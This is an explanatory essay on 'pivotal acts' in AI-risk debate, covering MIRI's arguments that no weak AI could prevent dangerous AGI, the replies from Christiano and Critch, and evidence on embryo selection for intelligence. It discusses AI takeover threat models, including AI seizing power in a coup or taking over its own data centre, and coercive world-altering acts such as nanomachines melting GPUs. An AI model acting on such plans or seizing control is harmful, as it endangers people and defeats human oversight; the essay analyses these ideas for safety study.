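# Modest Pivotal Acts: Human Intelligence Enhancement, Brain Uploading and AI-Assisted Persuasion

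## What a pivotal act is and where these proposals come from

In the literature on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building an AI that would kill everyone. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk from AI smarter than people. Much of the debate is about how large the act has to be. Some people hoped that a limited and fairly safe AI could perform a modest one by helping to make researchers more intelligent, copy human brains into computers, watch the world for dangerous AI projects, or persuade governments to stop them. MIRI's leaders came to believe that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform a pivotal act.

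According to MIRI's strategy update (2024), Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, which have been its focus since.

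### The vocabulary

That problem is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend, in particular without killing people. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for solving it in the revised version of his essay *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and that he would accept a powerful system that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

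Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason at least as well as people across most domains, including science and engineering. A narrow AI, such as a chess engine, is capable in one domain but not in most others. Narrow systems are the natural candidates for passive safety, which means being too weak to do great harm whatever their goals. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop anyone from building anything. A weak pivotal act would be decisive even though the AI that made it possible was too limited to be dangerous.

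A pivotal act would have to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. These figures are his judgement, and he does not derive them. If he is right, a careful developer who builds a safe AGI and then does little with it has achieved very little, because a careless developer will soon build an unsafe one. Even if all the large developers held back together, they would only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

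### From a minimal AGI to the least demanding act

In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described how it thought things might go well. It started from a good outcome, asked for the most likely way to reach it, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do now. In MIRI's account, humanity needs a stable period in which to settle its long-run future without haste, and that period can begin only once somebody has used a "risk-mitigating technology" to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected AGI to come before any other invention that could do this, so the technology would have to come from AGI. A trustworthy project would use an early AGI system to automate a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the acute risk period.

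MIRI called the system at the end of this chain a "minimal aligned AGI". MIRI reasoned that alignment is hard and that each added capability makes it harder, so developers should build in only the capabilities the job requires. Developers would also need a long enough lead over their rivals to work on safety, and they would need to understand their system well enough to say what each part of it was working on. They would therefore have to choose, early on, an approach to AGI that permits such understanding. MIRI's own research addressed this last requirement.

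Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the plan in a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if the world survived, but some readers thought it was MIRI's own programme of work and that the institute meant to build an AGI itself. MIRI also advised doing as much safety work as possible while limiting the system's abilities. Some readers mistook "minimal aligned" for "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending the least possible safety work.

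Two months earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had given the rule for deciding what the minimal system should do in *Minimality principle*. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps later AGIs from destroying the world, and the danger to minimise lies in the thinking that the plan requires of the AI. A plan with few alarming physical actions can still be a bad choice if the AI has to reason in dangerous ways. Under this rule, an act that looks mild, such as winning an argument with a government, has no automatic advantage over one that looks violent.

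The 2017 appeal did not say which technologies MIRI had in mind. In the thread on Bensinger's post, MIRI replied that some of these topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that several attempts to write about them had produced nothing the staff felt comfortable publishing. A reader later asked which technologies were meant, guessing that they included brain emulation and intelligence enhancement, but got no answer in the thread.

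Since 2017 MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that produces today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI was now "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". It listed a few possibilities, including housing a wider range of alignment research and committing to an entirely new approach, but did not list enhancement or uploading.

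MIRI's alignment research programme, most of it unpublished, failed. MIRI had not tried the modest acts, though people sometimes tell the story as if it had. The admission shows that MIRI had lost its favoured way of building an AGI that could safely do something pivotal. That gives a motive for wanting an act that requires less of the AI, but it isn't evidence about whether such an act exists.

### What counts as pivotal

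In *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He calls the term guarded, meaning that readers should resist stretching it, because people whose projects matter less than they hoped will be tempted to argue that their work is still relevant somehow. His example of something that doesn't qualify is an AI sealed up so tightly that it can only confirm whether chosen theorems have proofs. This AI would be very safe, and it would help alignment research by helping mathematics. But many other things help mathematics too, and the world would be in as much danger after the AI was built as before.

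The entry also uses a card metaphor to put rough numbers on the threshold. A dealer turns over cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and a black ace for a lethal one. A card that changes the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 percent to 90 percent is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1 percent does not count at all.

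Yudkowsky then sorts examples:

| Class | Examples in the Arbital entry |
|---|---|
| Pivotal | Enhancement after which the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones; a limited AGI that uploads people and runs them at speeds nearer an AI's, or prevents all hostile superintelligences, or supplies nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
| Borderline | A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies; gene therapy in wide use that brings everyone up to at least IQ 120 |
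| Not significant | A very expensive gain of 5 IQ points that works unreliably on people who are already very smart; a cure for cancer; a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; a billion dollars made on the stock market |
| Existential catastrophe | An unaligned AI that takes over; a brain scan so detailed that it gives away the brain's algorithms and leads rapidly to an unaligned neuromorphic AI, one built on principles copied from the brain |

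The three entries on intelligence differ in whom they help. The average IQ is set at 100, and about one person in eleven scores 120 or more, so the gene therapy would transform most lives and economies without making anyone smarter than the smartest people now living. The 5-point gain would not work on the people who might be doing the research. Only the first kind of enhancement would create a kind of mind that has not yet worked on alignment. Arbital gives no reasons for the borderline cases, but this reading fits all three entries.

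The entry gives an example of uploading in which an AI scans fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, so each copy lives through about 27 years in a calendar day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

The AI in that story is still capable enough to design and deploy molecular nanotechnology, and it understands an instruction to build a brain scanner well enough to carry it out without simulating whole human brains as test cases. Arbital describes it as limited because it does certain things and avoids others, such as modelling human minds in detail. Uploading's place on the list therefore shows that Yudkowsky thought the result would be large enough, but not that he thought a passively safe system could deliver it. The same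 entry leaves open which pivotal act could be done by an AI that avoids some other things and is therefore "a whole lot safer to build". The list also includes enhancement on its own, with no AI involved.

Older quotations need care because the meaning of "pivotal" changed in November 2021. Before then, it covered anything that settled humanity's fate, for good or ill, so the brain scan that leads to a hostile AI was on the same list as the uploads. That made it awkward to ask what the easiest pivotal act was, since destroying the world is presumably easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to limit the term to good outcomes, which was what most researchers already meant by it.

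Some people dispute the definition's exclusion of small contributions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, proposes that the world pursue the same end through a gradual process spread over many institutions and states. In the discussion under it, one commenter complained that the definition rules out from the start any plan made of many small shifts that add up. He traced the dispute to prior beliefs about how smoothly the world changes course and how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic. A defender of the concept answered that a pivotal act is less like a gamble than a specific solution to a specific problem, and that humanity loses something if it makes the subject taboo and then turns out to need such an act. The exclusion seems to affect the four proposals unequally. It counts against persuasion, which makes small shifts in a large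 pool of opinion, more than against a group of uploads, who would be the only uploads in the world and so not a small addition to an existing pool.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's stock example of the size of act required is melting every GPU on Earth. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems. In September 2021, he had a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, about what the first developers of AGI would have to do with it. Yudkowsky estimated that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years, and that one of them would have to use it in that time to keep the others from ending the world. In his example, that actor would build self-replicating machines on the molecular scale and release them into the open air to melt the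 GPUs.

He says that he does not advocate this. The machines would have to find their targets in the complex outdoor world without harming anything else, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. In *AGI Ruin* he calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He adds that it has to be an overestimate, because if nothing smaller would do, burning the GPUs would be the right answer and he could not disown it. The example also tests alignment proposals. He writes that many authors, when asked how their method would align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs, turn out to have a method for a system that either could not do it or could do it but would not be easy to align.

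There is also a rhetorical purpose. Yudkowsky holds that every act strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public and be taken seriously. When Critch sketched an "AI immune system" that would include a worldwide network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters to disable machines running rogue AI, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. He said he had chosen a blunt phrase to be frank that such things are scary, whereas vague plans only sound gentler.

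Burning every GPU is a seriously flawed yardstick because outsiders can't tell how mildly it overestimates what a pivotal act requires. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had another act in mind that was easier to align and just as politically unacceptable, but he did not name it. If the weakest sufficient act is only slightly less powerful than burning every GPU, smarter researchers and better arguments are nowhere near it, though they might be if it is much less powerful.

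### The state of the record

Gaps like this are common throughout the subject. MIRI kept most of its research from these years private. The transcript with Ngo is complete apart from small edits, but another conversation from the same month, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (Yudkowsky, 2021), was published "partially redacted" and with the other participants anonymous. Outsiders were still learning of new assessments from comment threads in 2025. Under a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee speaking personally called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet and said that it had produced essentially nothing.

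Yudkowsky rejects weak pivotal acts as a class in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "there are no pivotal weak uses." His only example is letting GPT-4, a 2023 language model, loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments, which is close to AI-assisted persuasion. He doesn't mention enhancement or uploading in that passage, so any verdict on them is the reader's own inference from his general argument. MIRI does not appear to have published any text that considers and rejects enhancement, uploading, surveillance and persuasion one by one.

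The available comments that name intelligence enhancement or uploading are mostly favourable. A commenter who defended pivotal acts in the thread under Critch's post liked the idea of using AGI to create thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene with less destruction. MIRI reported, in a footnote to its explanation of why it turned in 2023 towards seeking an international halt to AI development, that Soares and Yudkowsky both wanted humanity to pursue cognitive enhancement, for instance through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who would result.

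## Why MIRI concluded that no weak AI could do enough

Yudkowsky makes his case against weak pivotal acts in points 5, 6, 7 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*, the numbered list of dangers he published in 2022 and later revised. The points are short and overlap, and the reader has to piece the argument together.

### The argument

Point 5 addresses proposals to use AI only for a task that seems safe. Yudkowsky says nearly all of them fail in one of two ways, a problem he calls the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. Sometimes the task requires powerful thinking, so the AI that performs it is not passively safe. More often the task is safe, but a developer who sticks to it does nothing to stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

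In point 6, Yudkowsky concludes that alignment research hasn't succeeded if it can align only a weak system. The developer has to align a system that performs one very large task, and use it while few or no others have AGI. He thinks any task that could realistically stop half a dozen other would-be builders of AGI would require the AI to work in a dangerous domain. An AI that could burn all the GPUs, for instance, would have both the ability and the permission to build nanotechnology.

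In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that no AI powerful enough to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence is safe merely because it is weak. A developer cannot stop its rivals today, because they do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as it is. It therefore turns to AI for something that it could not work out for itself and was not close to working out. Stopping every rival also takes a great deal of power over the world, which the AI would need to have.

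The argument depends mostly on its last step, which Yudkowsky asserts in point 7 more than he argues for it. Some AI systems already do things that people cannot, and they are not dangerous. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Yudkowsky cites it against critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. He needs a narrower claim, that the abilities that would let a developer stop its rivals are either dangerous themselves or come with dangerous ones. Point 8 supports this by arguing that the best methods for solving the problems we want an AI to solve also work on problems we would rather it did not solve.

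The wording of point 7 has changed since 2022. In the original, which Critch quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody "in this community" had named a "pivotal weak act". The revised text uses "pivotal weak use", which makes it clearer that he means something done with an AI. It also drops "in this community", so the claim now covers everybody, though he cites no wider search.

### Four conditions

Point 7 packs several requirements into a single sentence. Yudkowsky does not list them, but they can be restated as four conditions that a weak pivotal act would have to meet:

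- **Need:** people cannot perform the act without AI.
- **Safety:** an AI able to perform the act, or to make it possible, is still passively safe.
- **Speed:** the act is complete before a rival builds a dangerous AGI.
- **Durability:** the effect lasts, and it holds against everyone who might build such an AGI later, including people who have not yet started.

The usual complaints about modest proposals are each that the proposal fails one of these conditions. A proposal is too dangerous if it fails on safety, and too slow if it fails on speed. It is too weak if it fails on durability, meaning that the AI does what its developers wanted in time, but somebody builds the dangerous AGI anyway. Yudkowsky's sponge is an extreme case. Another is a plan that stops Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless developer, but leaves an open-source group to destroy the world a year later.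 If a proposal failed on need, that would be good news, because people could start on the act at once without waiting for the AI.

It is hard, though perhaps not impossible, for an AI to be both safe and necessary for a pivotal act. If an AI is too weak to be dangerous, a large and determined group of people could probably do whatever it can do. But an AI may outdo people by being fast or cheap without being especially cunning, and a weak pivotal act would have to rely on an advantage of that kind.

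Speed and durability are also connected, because delay is worth something only if somebody uses it to finish something durable. In the 2021 conversation about AGI interventions, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether spreading public fear of AI research might help by making every project harder. Yudkowsky asked what three months or two years of delay would be for if everyone died at the end. Enhancement and uploading would produce better researchers, who would still have to end the danger. The speed condition covers their work too, so a project that delivers smarter people a month before the deadline has not met it.

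### Why a cheaply trained skill would not carry over

In point 11, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't meet the safety condition by training an AI on some harmless task, keeping its ability at a safe level, and then using that skill to save the world.

AI systems get much of their skill from enormous numbers of attempts. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed human knowledge of the game after about a day. It could learn this way because losing a game does no harm. Yudkowsky argues that a world-changing task allows no such practice. A million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, and a developer would not get even a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The developer therefore has to train the AI on something cheaper and safer and rely on the skill carrying over to a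 task the AI has never tried. Researchers call this generalising out of distribution, where the distribution is the range of situations the AI met in training.

If the AI's skill does not carry over from training to the pivotal act, the AI is safe but cannot perform the act. If the skill does carry over, the AI is working in conditions where its behaviour is untested, so its good behaviour has to carry over too. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, the developer can't find out whether it does by letting the AI fail, because one failure at that level of ability kills everyone. He says nobody knows of a case in which a safe level of skill, cheaply trained, would be enough to perform the act.

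The argument is strongest for tasks that cannot be split into smaller ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to point 11 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects that the first AI systems to carry out impressive technological projects will train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, and that developers will then combine these abilities in large collaborations that include many people at first and fewer over time. He thinks Yudkowsky is not engaging with the kind of system that developers are likely to build.

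Human engineering already works somewhat like this. The people who design a new type of aircraft have each practised their own part of the job many times, even though nobody gets a thousand attempts at the whole aircraft. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the claim that an AI must make one leap from its training to the task. It gives less support to the idea of passive safety, because a collaboration of AI systems that can design nanotechnology has a dangerous ability as a whole, even if each member does only a little. Its safety would depend on the people supervising it, and Christiano expects their share of the work to shrink.

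### How much time there is

Whether an act is too slow depends on how long it will be before somebody can build an AGI that would destroy the world, and on how much longer it will be before a second actor can.

Yudkowsky's estimates of the gap vary. In *AGI Ruin* he usually gives six months, but also one year, two years and, in one place, "six months or three years". In the 2021 conversation he gave three months or two years and described how the time might run out. He guessed that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would have AGI first and that another group would follow within a year, unless a government stole the code sooner. If the second group were the AI company Anthropic, it might also refrain from running its system at full strength. After two years the technology would begin to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. He expected the fourth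 group to run its system at full strength even if the first three held back.

These figures can fairly be summarized as six months to two years, and they depend on how well developers keep secrets. He thought that if a company began to close its research only in the last months before AGI, almost everything a rival needed would already be public, and the rival would have about three months of work left. Developers who had kept their methods secret for years would presumably have longer before a rival caught up.

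The time until the first dangerous AGI is harder to estimate. In 2021 Nate Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85 percent. He knew of no project that seemed close to AGI, but said he would not be very surprised to learn of one, and that the news might come in two years or in twenty. Christiano wrote in 2022 that catastrophically risky AI systems could plausibly exist soon, and he doubted that people would agree about this before such systems posed a serious risk.

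A developer that needs an AGI for its act has only the gap in which to carry it out. An act that needs only a weak AI can begin as soon as that AI exists, so it also has the time left before the first dangerous AGI. When Soares made his estimate, that time could have been two years or several decades. Yudkowsky's refrain that a rival will destroy the world six months later therefore understates the time available for a weak act, unless the AI it requires arrives only shortly before AGI. That might well happen if the act involves difficult science.

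### What a failed search shows

Yudkowsky supports his conclusion partly by pointing out that nobody has named a weak pivotal act. That is good evidence only if people have searched thoroughly, and there is little sign that they have. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the absence is "not for want of people looking", but he lists no candidates that people examined and rejected. In the thread under Critch's post, written the same month, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called for more brainstorming about pivotal acts because there "just hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate about pathways". The two statements are hard to reconcile. MIRI may have searched more thoroughly in private, but outsiders cannot check.

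Yudkowsky also says there is no reason a weak pivotal act should exist. This is a better argument because it does not depend on who has looked for one. There is some level of ability at which an AI could stop all the other developers, and some level at which it becomes dangerous. Nothing guarantees that the first level is lower than the second, or that it is higher, and the order might differ from one kind of act to another. The argument therefore justifies doubt about any particular proposal, but not Yudkowsky's flat statement that no weak pivotal act exists.

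Defenders of his conclusion also reply that a pivotal act has to disrupt other laboratories' bad plans. If an AI can defeat the plans of a well-funded laboratory that is trying to protect them, its builders should expect it to be able to defeat their plans too. This would not by itself end the world, but the AI could take control of the data centre it runs in, so it would not be passively safe.

The reply works well against sabotage and other uses of force, but less well against an act to which the other laboratories consent, since an AI that helps to negotiate an agreement need not be able to break into anything. Such an agreement would be difficult, though, because there are many developers in several countries, the profits are large, and each party would need some way to check that the others were keeping their word. If people could overcome these difficulties by themselves, they would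 not need the AI, and if they could not, the AI would have to be better than they are at dealing with powerful and unwilling people.

Enhancement and uploading avoid the reply in another way. Making some researchers smarter does not disrupt anyone's plans. If those researchers later stop the other laboratories, the AI that helped produce them could still meet the safety condition, but only because the researchers, not the AI, would have the dangerous ability.

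### Christiano's alternative: many small contributions

Christiano thinks the search for a weak pivotal act rests on a mistake about how AI will develop, and he does not propose one. He calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and writes that no single act has to be pivotal for the risk to fall a great deal. He still shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm. He believes there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that little time may separate weak AI systems from very strong ones.

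He names three ways aligned AI systems could together reduce the risk. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. "Free energy" is a metaphor from physics for opportunities that nobody has taken yet. If well-behaved AI systems were already doing the profitable work and making the easy discoveries, a new hostile AI would find fewer ways to get far ahead of everyone else.

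This picture depends on AI becoming useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects AI systems to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes, at first on a small scale. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He also argues that before any AI can use nanotechnology to overpower humanity, other AI systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research and development. If he is right, Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a lone developer has to save the world, would never arise.

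Christiano also objects to the politics of pivotal acts. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for one limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. Ordinary political persuasion may rarely succeed, but he gives it a higher chance of working than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

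He describes his list of disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and it should be weighed accordingly. He acknowledges that AI that speeds up alignment research also speeds up the research that makes AI dangerous, but he does not show that alignment would benefit more. He also retracted a phrase expressing the most hopeful version of his view, that AI systems would make human work on alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world.

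MIRI's side argues that aligning systems as powerful as any unaligned one may still not be enough. If attacking is easier than defending, one hostile system may need to succeed only once, so somebody would still have to stop such systems from appearing. Those who favour the gradual view reply that the balance between attack and defence will shift by degrees, and that states with capable AI will have time to respond with better defences, laws and treaties. This is a factual disagreement that neither side has settled.

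Commenting under Critch's post, Bensinger argued from two premises that a pivotal act is needed. The first is that AGI is an invention, so at some moment it goes from not working to working. The second is that general intelligence is very powerful once it works. If both are true, AGI becomes dangerous suddenly and people have to act quickly. The many small contributions Christiano describes require a long period in which AI is useful but not yet lethal. Evidence of such a period only partly supports him, because AI can be useful for years without making alignment easier.

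### Critch's alternative: a process spread over many institutions

Critch accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than Christiano does. He quotes Yudkowsky's statement that no weak pivotal act exists and calls it correct. But he takes this as a reason for no single institution to attempt a pivotal act. If only a dangerous act would be large enough, a laboratory that plans one is dangerous too.

Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to burn everyone else's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who will hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory.

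Critch wants many companies and states to each do part of the work of reaching a pivotal outcome, meaning a world that has moved onto a safer path. His example is the "AI immune system", which different countries and firms could build piece by piece. He argues that this would be safer, because the world would not change all at once, and easier, because the people involved would not keep alarming others. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

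Yudkowsky complained that the proposal was too vague for anyone to judge how frightening it was. Bensinger was more conciliatory. He welcomed work on pivotal processes but expected that something more local and sudden would be necessary, and he did not want to rule that out in advance. He also worried that having many steps and participants would obscure a plan's flaws and slow it to the speed of a committee.

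Bensinger's best point is that a rule against pivotal acts might make each AI project "safer", in the sense of less likely to cause a disaster, while making a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, when the American drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field down, but he did not want to slow a careful project that was already building its AGI, since he expected less careful rivals to be faster anyway.

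The people in the thread still disagreed widely at the end. Bensinger estimated that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process will be how it happens. A commenter on the other side gave roughly the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts. Another commenter wrote that one can at least see how the world would be safe if nobody else had the hardware for AGI, and that nobody had described an equally clear result for a process. This is a fair criticism of Critch's post, which offers the immune system as a placeholder and asks readers to assume that it would be enough.

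For the most part, Christiano and Critch do not refute Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could do enough. Critch agrees with it, and Christiano rejects the question it answers. But if either is right about how humanity could become safe, a modest proposal should not be judged by whether it would bring lasting safety by itself. It would be enough for smarter researchers or a better-informed government to make the next step more likely while there was still time to take it.

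## Human intelligence enhancement: methods, size of the gain and delay

Human intelligence enhancement means using biological or technical methods to raise people's cognitive ability well beyond what education achieves. Enhanced researchers could help only if they were much smarter than today's and ready before somebody built a dangerous AGI. Most of the proposed methods act on embryos, so the people who benefit would have to grow up first, though a few would act on adults.

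IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion is that far above the average, so probably nobody alive is. He thinks that guiding the creation of AGI will require solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. He does not aim higher because each further change to the process that creates people adds risk. Enhancement on that scale would count as pivotal by Arbital's standard. No test can measure an IQ of 205, and IQ is only a rough stand-in for the ability to solve hard problems, so the figure is only a rough description of the goal.

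Evolution gives a general reason to doubt that large gains are available. If a simple change could have made the brain smarter but did not evolve, it probably had a drawback. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists several ways around it. Food is plentiful now, so a brain that burns more energy is no longer much of a handicap. People may also value intelligence enough to accept having fewer descendants in exchange, a trade that natural selection would not favor. And they can select for intelligence more strongly than nature ever has.

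### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, of which doctors transfer one to the mother. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as intelligence by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and intelligence test results of very large numbers of people. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

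The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is the product of three numbers:

gain = M × r × s

M is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average draw. For 10 embryos, it is 1.54. The score's accuracy within families, r, is the difference in IQ, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in the score between siblings. The spread among siblings, s, is 10.6 IQ points. This is the population's standard deviation of 15 divided by the square root of two, because the genetic variance within a family is half that in the population. If r is 0.3, the gain from 10 embryos is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points.

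M and s are close to fixed, so the dispute is about r. A score that predicts well among strangers may do much worse among siblings, because some of its accuracy comes from differences between families. Children whose parents have many of the relevant variants also tend to grow up in richer and better-educated homes. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction does not help choose among them.

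Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured the loss. They tested whether, in 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins, the twin with the higher polygenic score also did better on intelligence tests and at school. They compared the results with the score's accuracy among 6,972 unrelated people. For cognitive and educational traits, prediction was only about half as accurate within families. For height and body mass index, it kept most of its accuracy. Families' socioeconomic status largely accounted for the drop in cognitive and educational prediction. Lin and colleagues report that existing scores explain up to 11 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.33. Halving that accuracy to about 0.17 reduces the gain from selecting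 among 10 embryos to less than 3 points.

The highest published accuracy comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Its researchers compared 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found an r of 0.36 on a 13-question test. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, which makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. After correcting for this and adding a smaller sample of American children, they estimated an r of 0.45. At that accuracy, choosing the highest-scoring of 10 embryos would add 7.3 IQ points. But the company kept the formula for its score secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the estimated accuracy.

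The geneticist Sasha Gusev criticizes embryo selection, but his numbers are not far from these. His article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates the gain from the best possible score. A large study of siblings found that common genetic variants account for 14 percent of the differences in IQ within families, and no score built from those variants can explain more than that. This ceiling corresponds to an r of 0.37. Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found that selecting from 10 embryos with a score at this ceiling would gain 6 points. The score available when he wrote explained only 4.9 percent, which gives 3.6 points by the formula. Herasight's corrected estimate is above Gusev's ceiling, probably because it corrects for the imperfection of IQ tests and his ceiling does not.

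| Embryos | r = 0.17 (half the accuracy among strangers) | r = 0.30 (assumed above) | r = 0.37 (Gusev's ceiling) | r = 0.45 (Herasight's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 |

Enthusiasts give similar figures. GeneSmith and kman (2025), two pseudonymous founders of a gene-editing company, expect in *How to Make Superbabies* a gain of about 2 IQ points from choosing among two embryos, 6 from 10 and 10.5 from 100. Extra embryos soon add little, and couples rarely have many to choose from. A typical IVF cycle yields about five, according to *Superbabies: Putting the Pieces Together*. Gusev calls even the 10 in the usual example "already quite optimistic."

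Karavani and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Using the weaker scores of that time, they estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They derived the gain from the theory that animal breeders use and, as Gusev reports, confirmed their result with data from large families.

All these gains are averages. Gusev points out that when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average, so a couple could not tell from their child's test results whether the selection had worked. This uncertainty matters more when the goal is to produce one brilliant researcher than when it is to make a generation slightly smarter.

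Gusev also describes a result that nobody has explained well. Researchers can separate a genetic variant's effect on the person who carries it from its association with that person's family environment. In British data on cognitive ability, the two had a correlation of −0.59, as though the variants that raise a child's intelligence also made the family environment worse. Gusev doubts that they do and suspects an unknown source of error in the data. If so, the error could also distort the scores that companies use to choose embryos.

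Embryo selection adds roughly 3 to 7 IQ points, about the same as the very expensive 5-point gain that Arbital lists as not significant. The comparison is a little unfair to embryo selection, because a whole country could use it. If the average IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 percent, but they would be the same kind of very smart people who already exist.

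In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom judged that embryo selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts over the next 50 years." Shulman worked on the paper while a research fellow at MIRI (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013), so people close to the institute knew early on that simple selection was weak.

### What the screening companies claim

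Parents can already buy embryo selection for intelligence. GeneSmith and kman write that the company Heliospect quietly began offering it around 2023, and they put the benefit at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. GeneSmith previously worked on embryo selection at Genomic Prediction, another screening company. The range is plausible if the genetic scores predict intelligence as well as the companies believe.

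Other companies sell predictions of health and longevity. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Herasight's claim that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. When the blogger tried the company's index on 20 embryos, the best one gained 1.66 years. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* announces that the technology is ready, but also warns that customers can hardly judge a company's results unless the company is open about its methods. By that standard, customers can't fully judge Herasight's own intelligence score.

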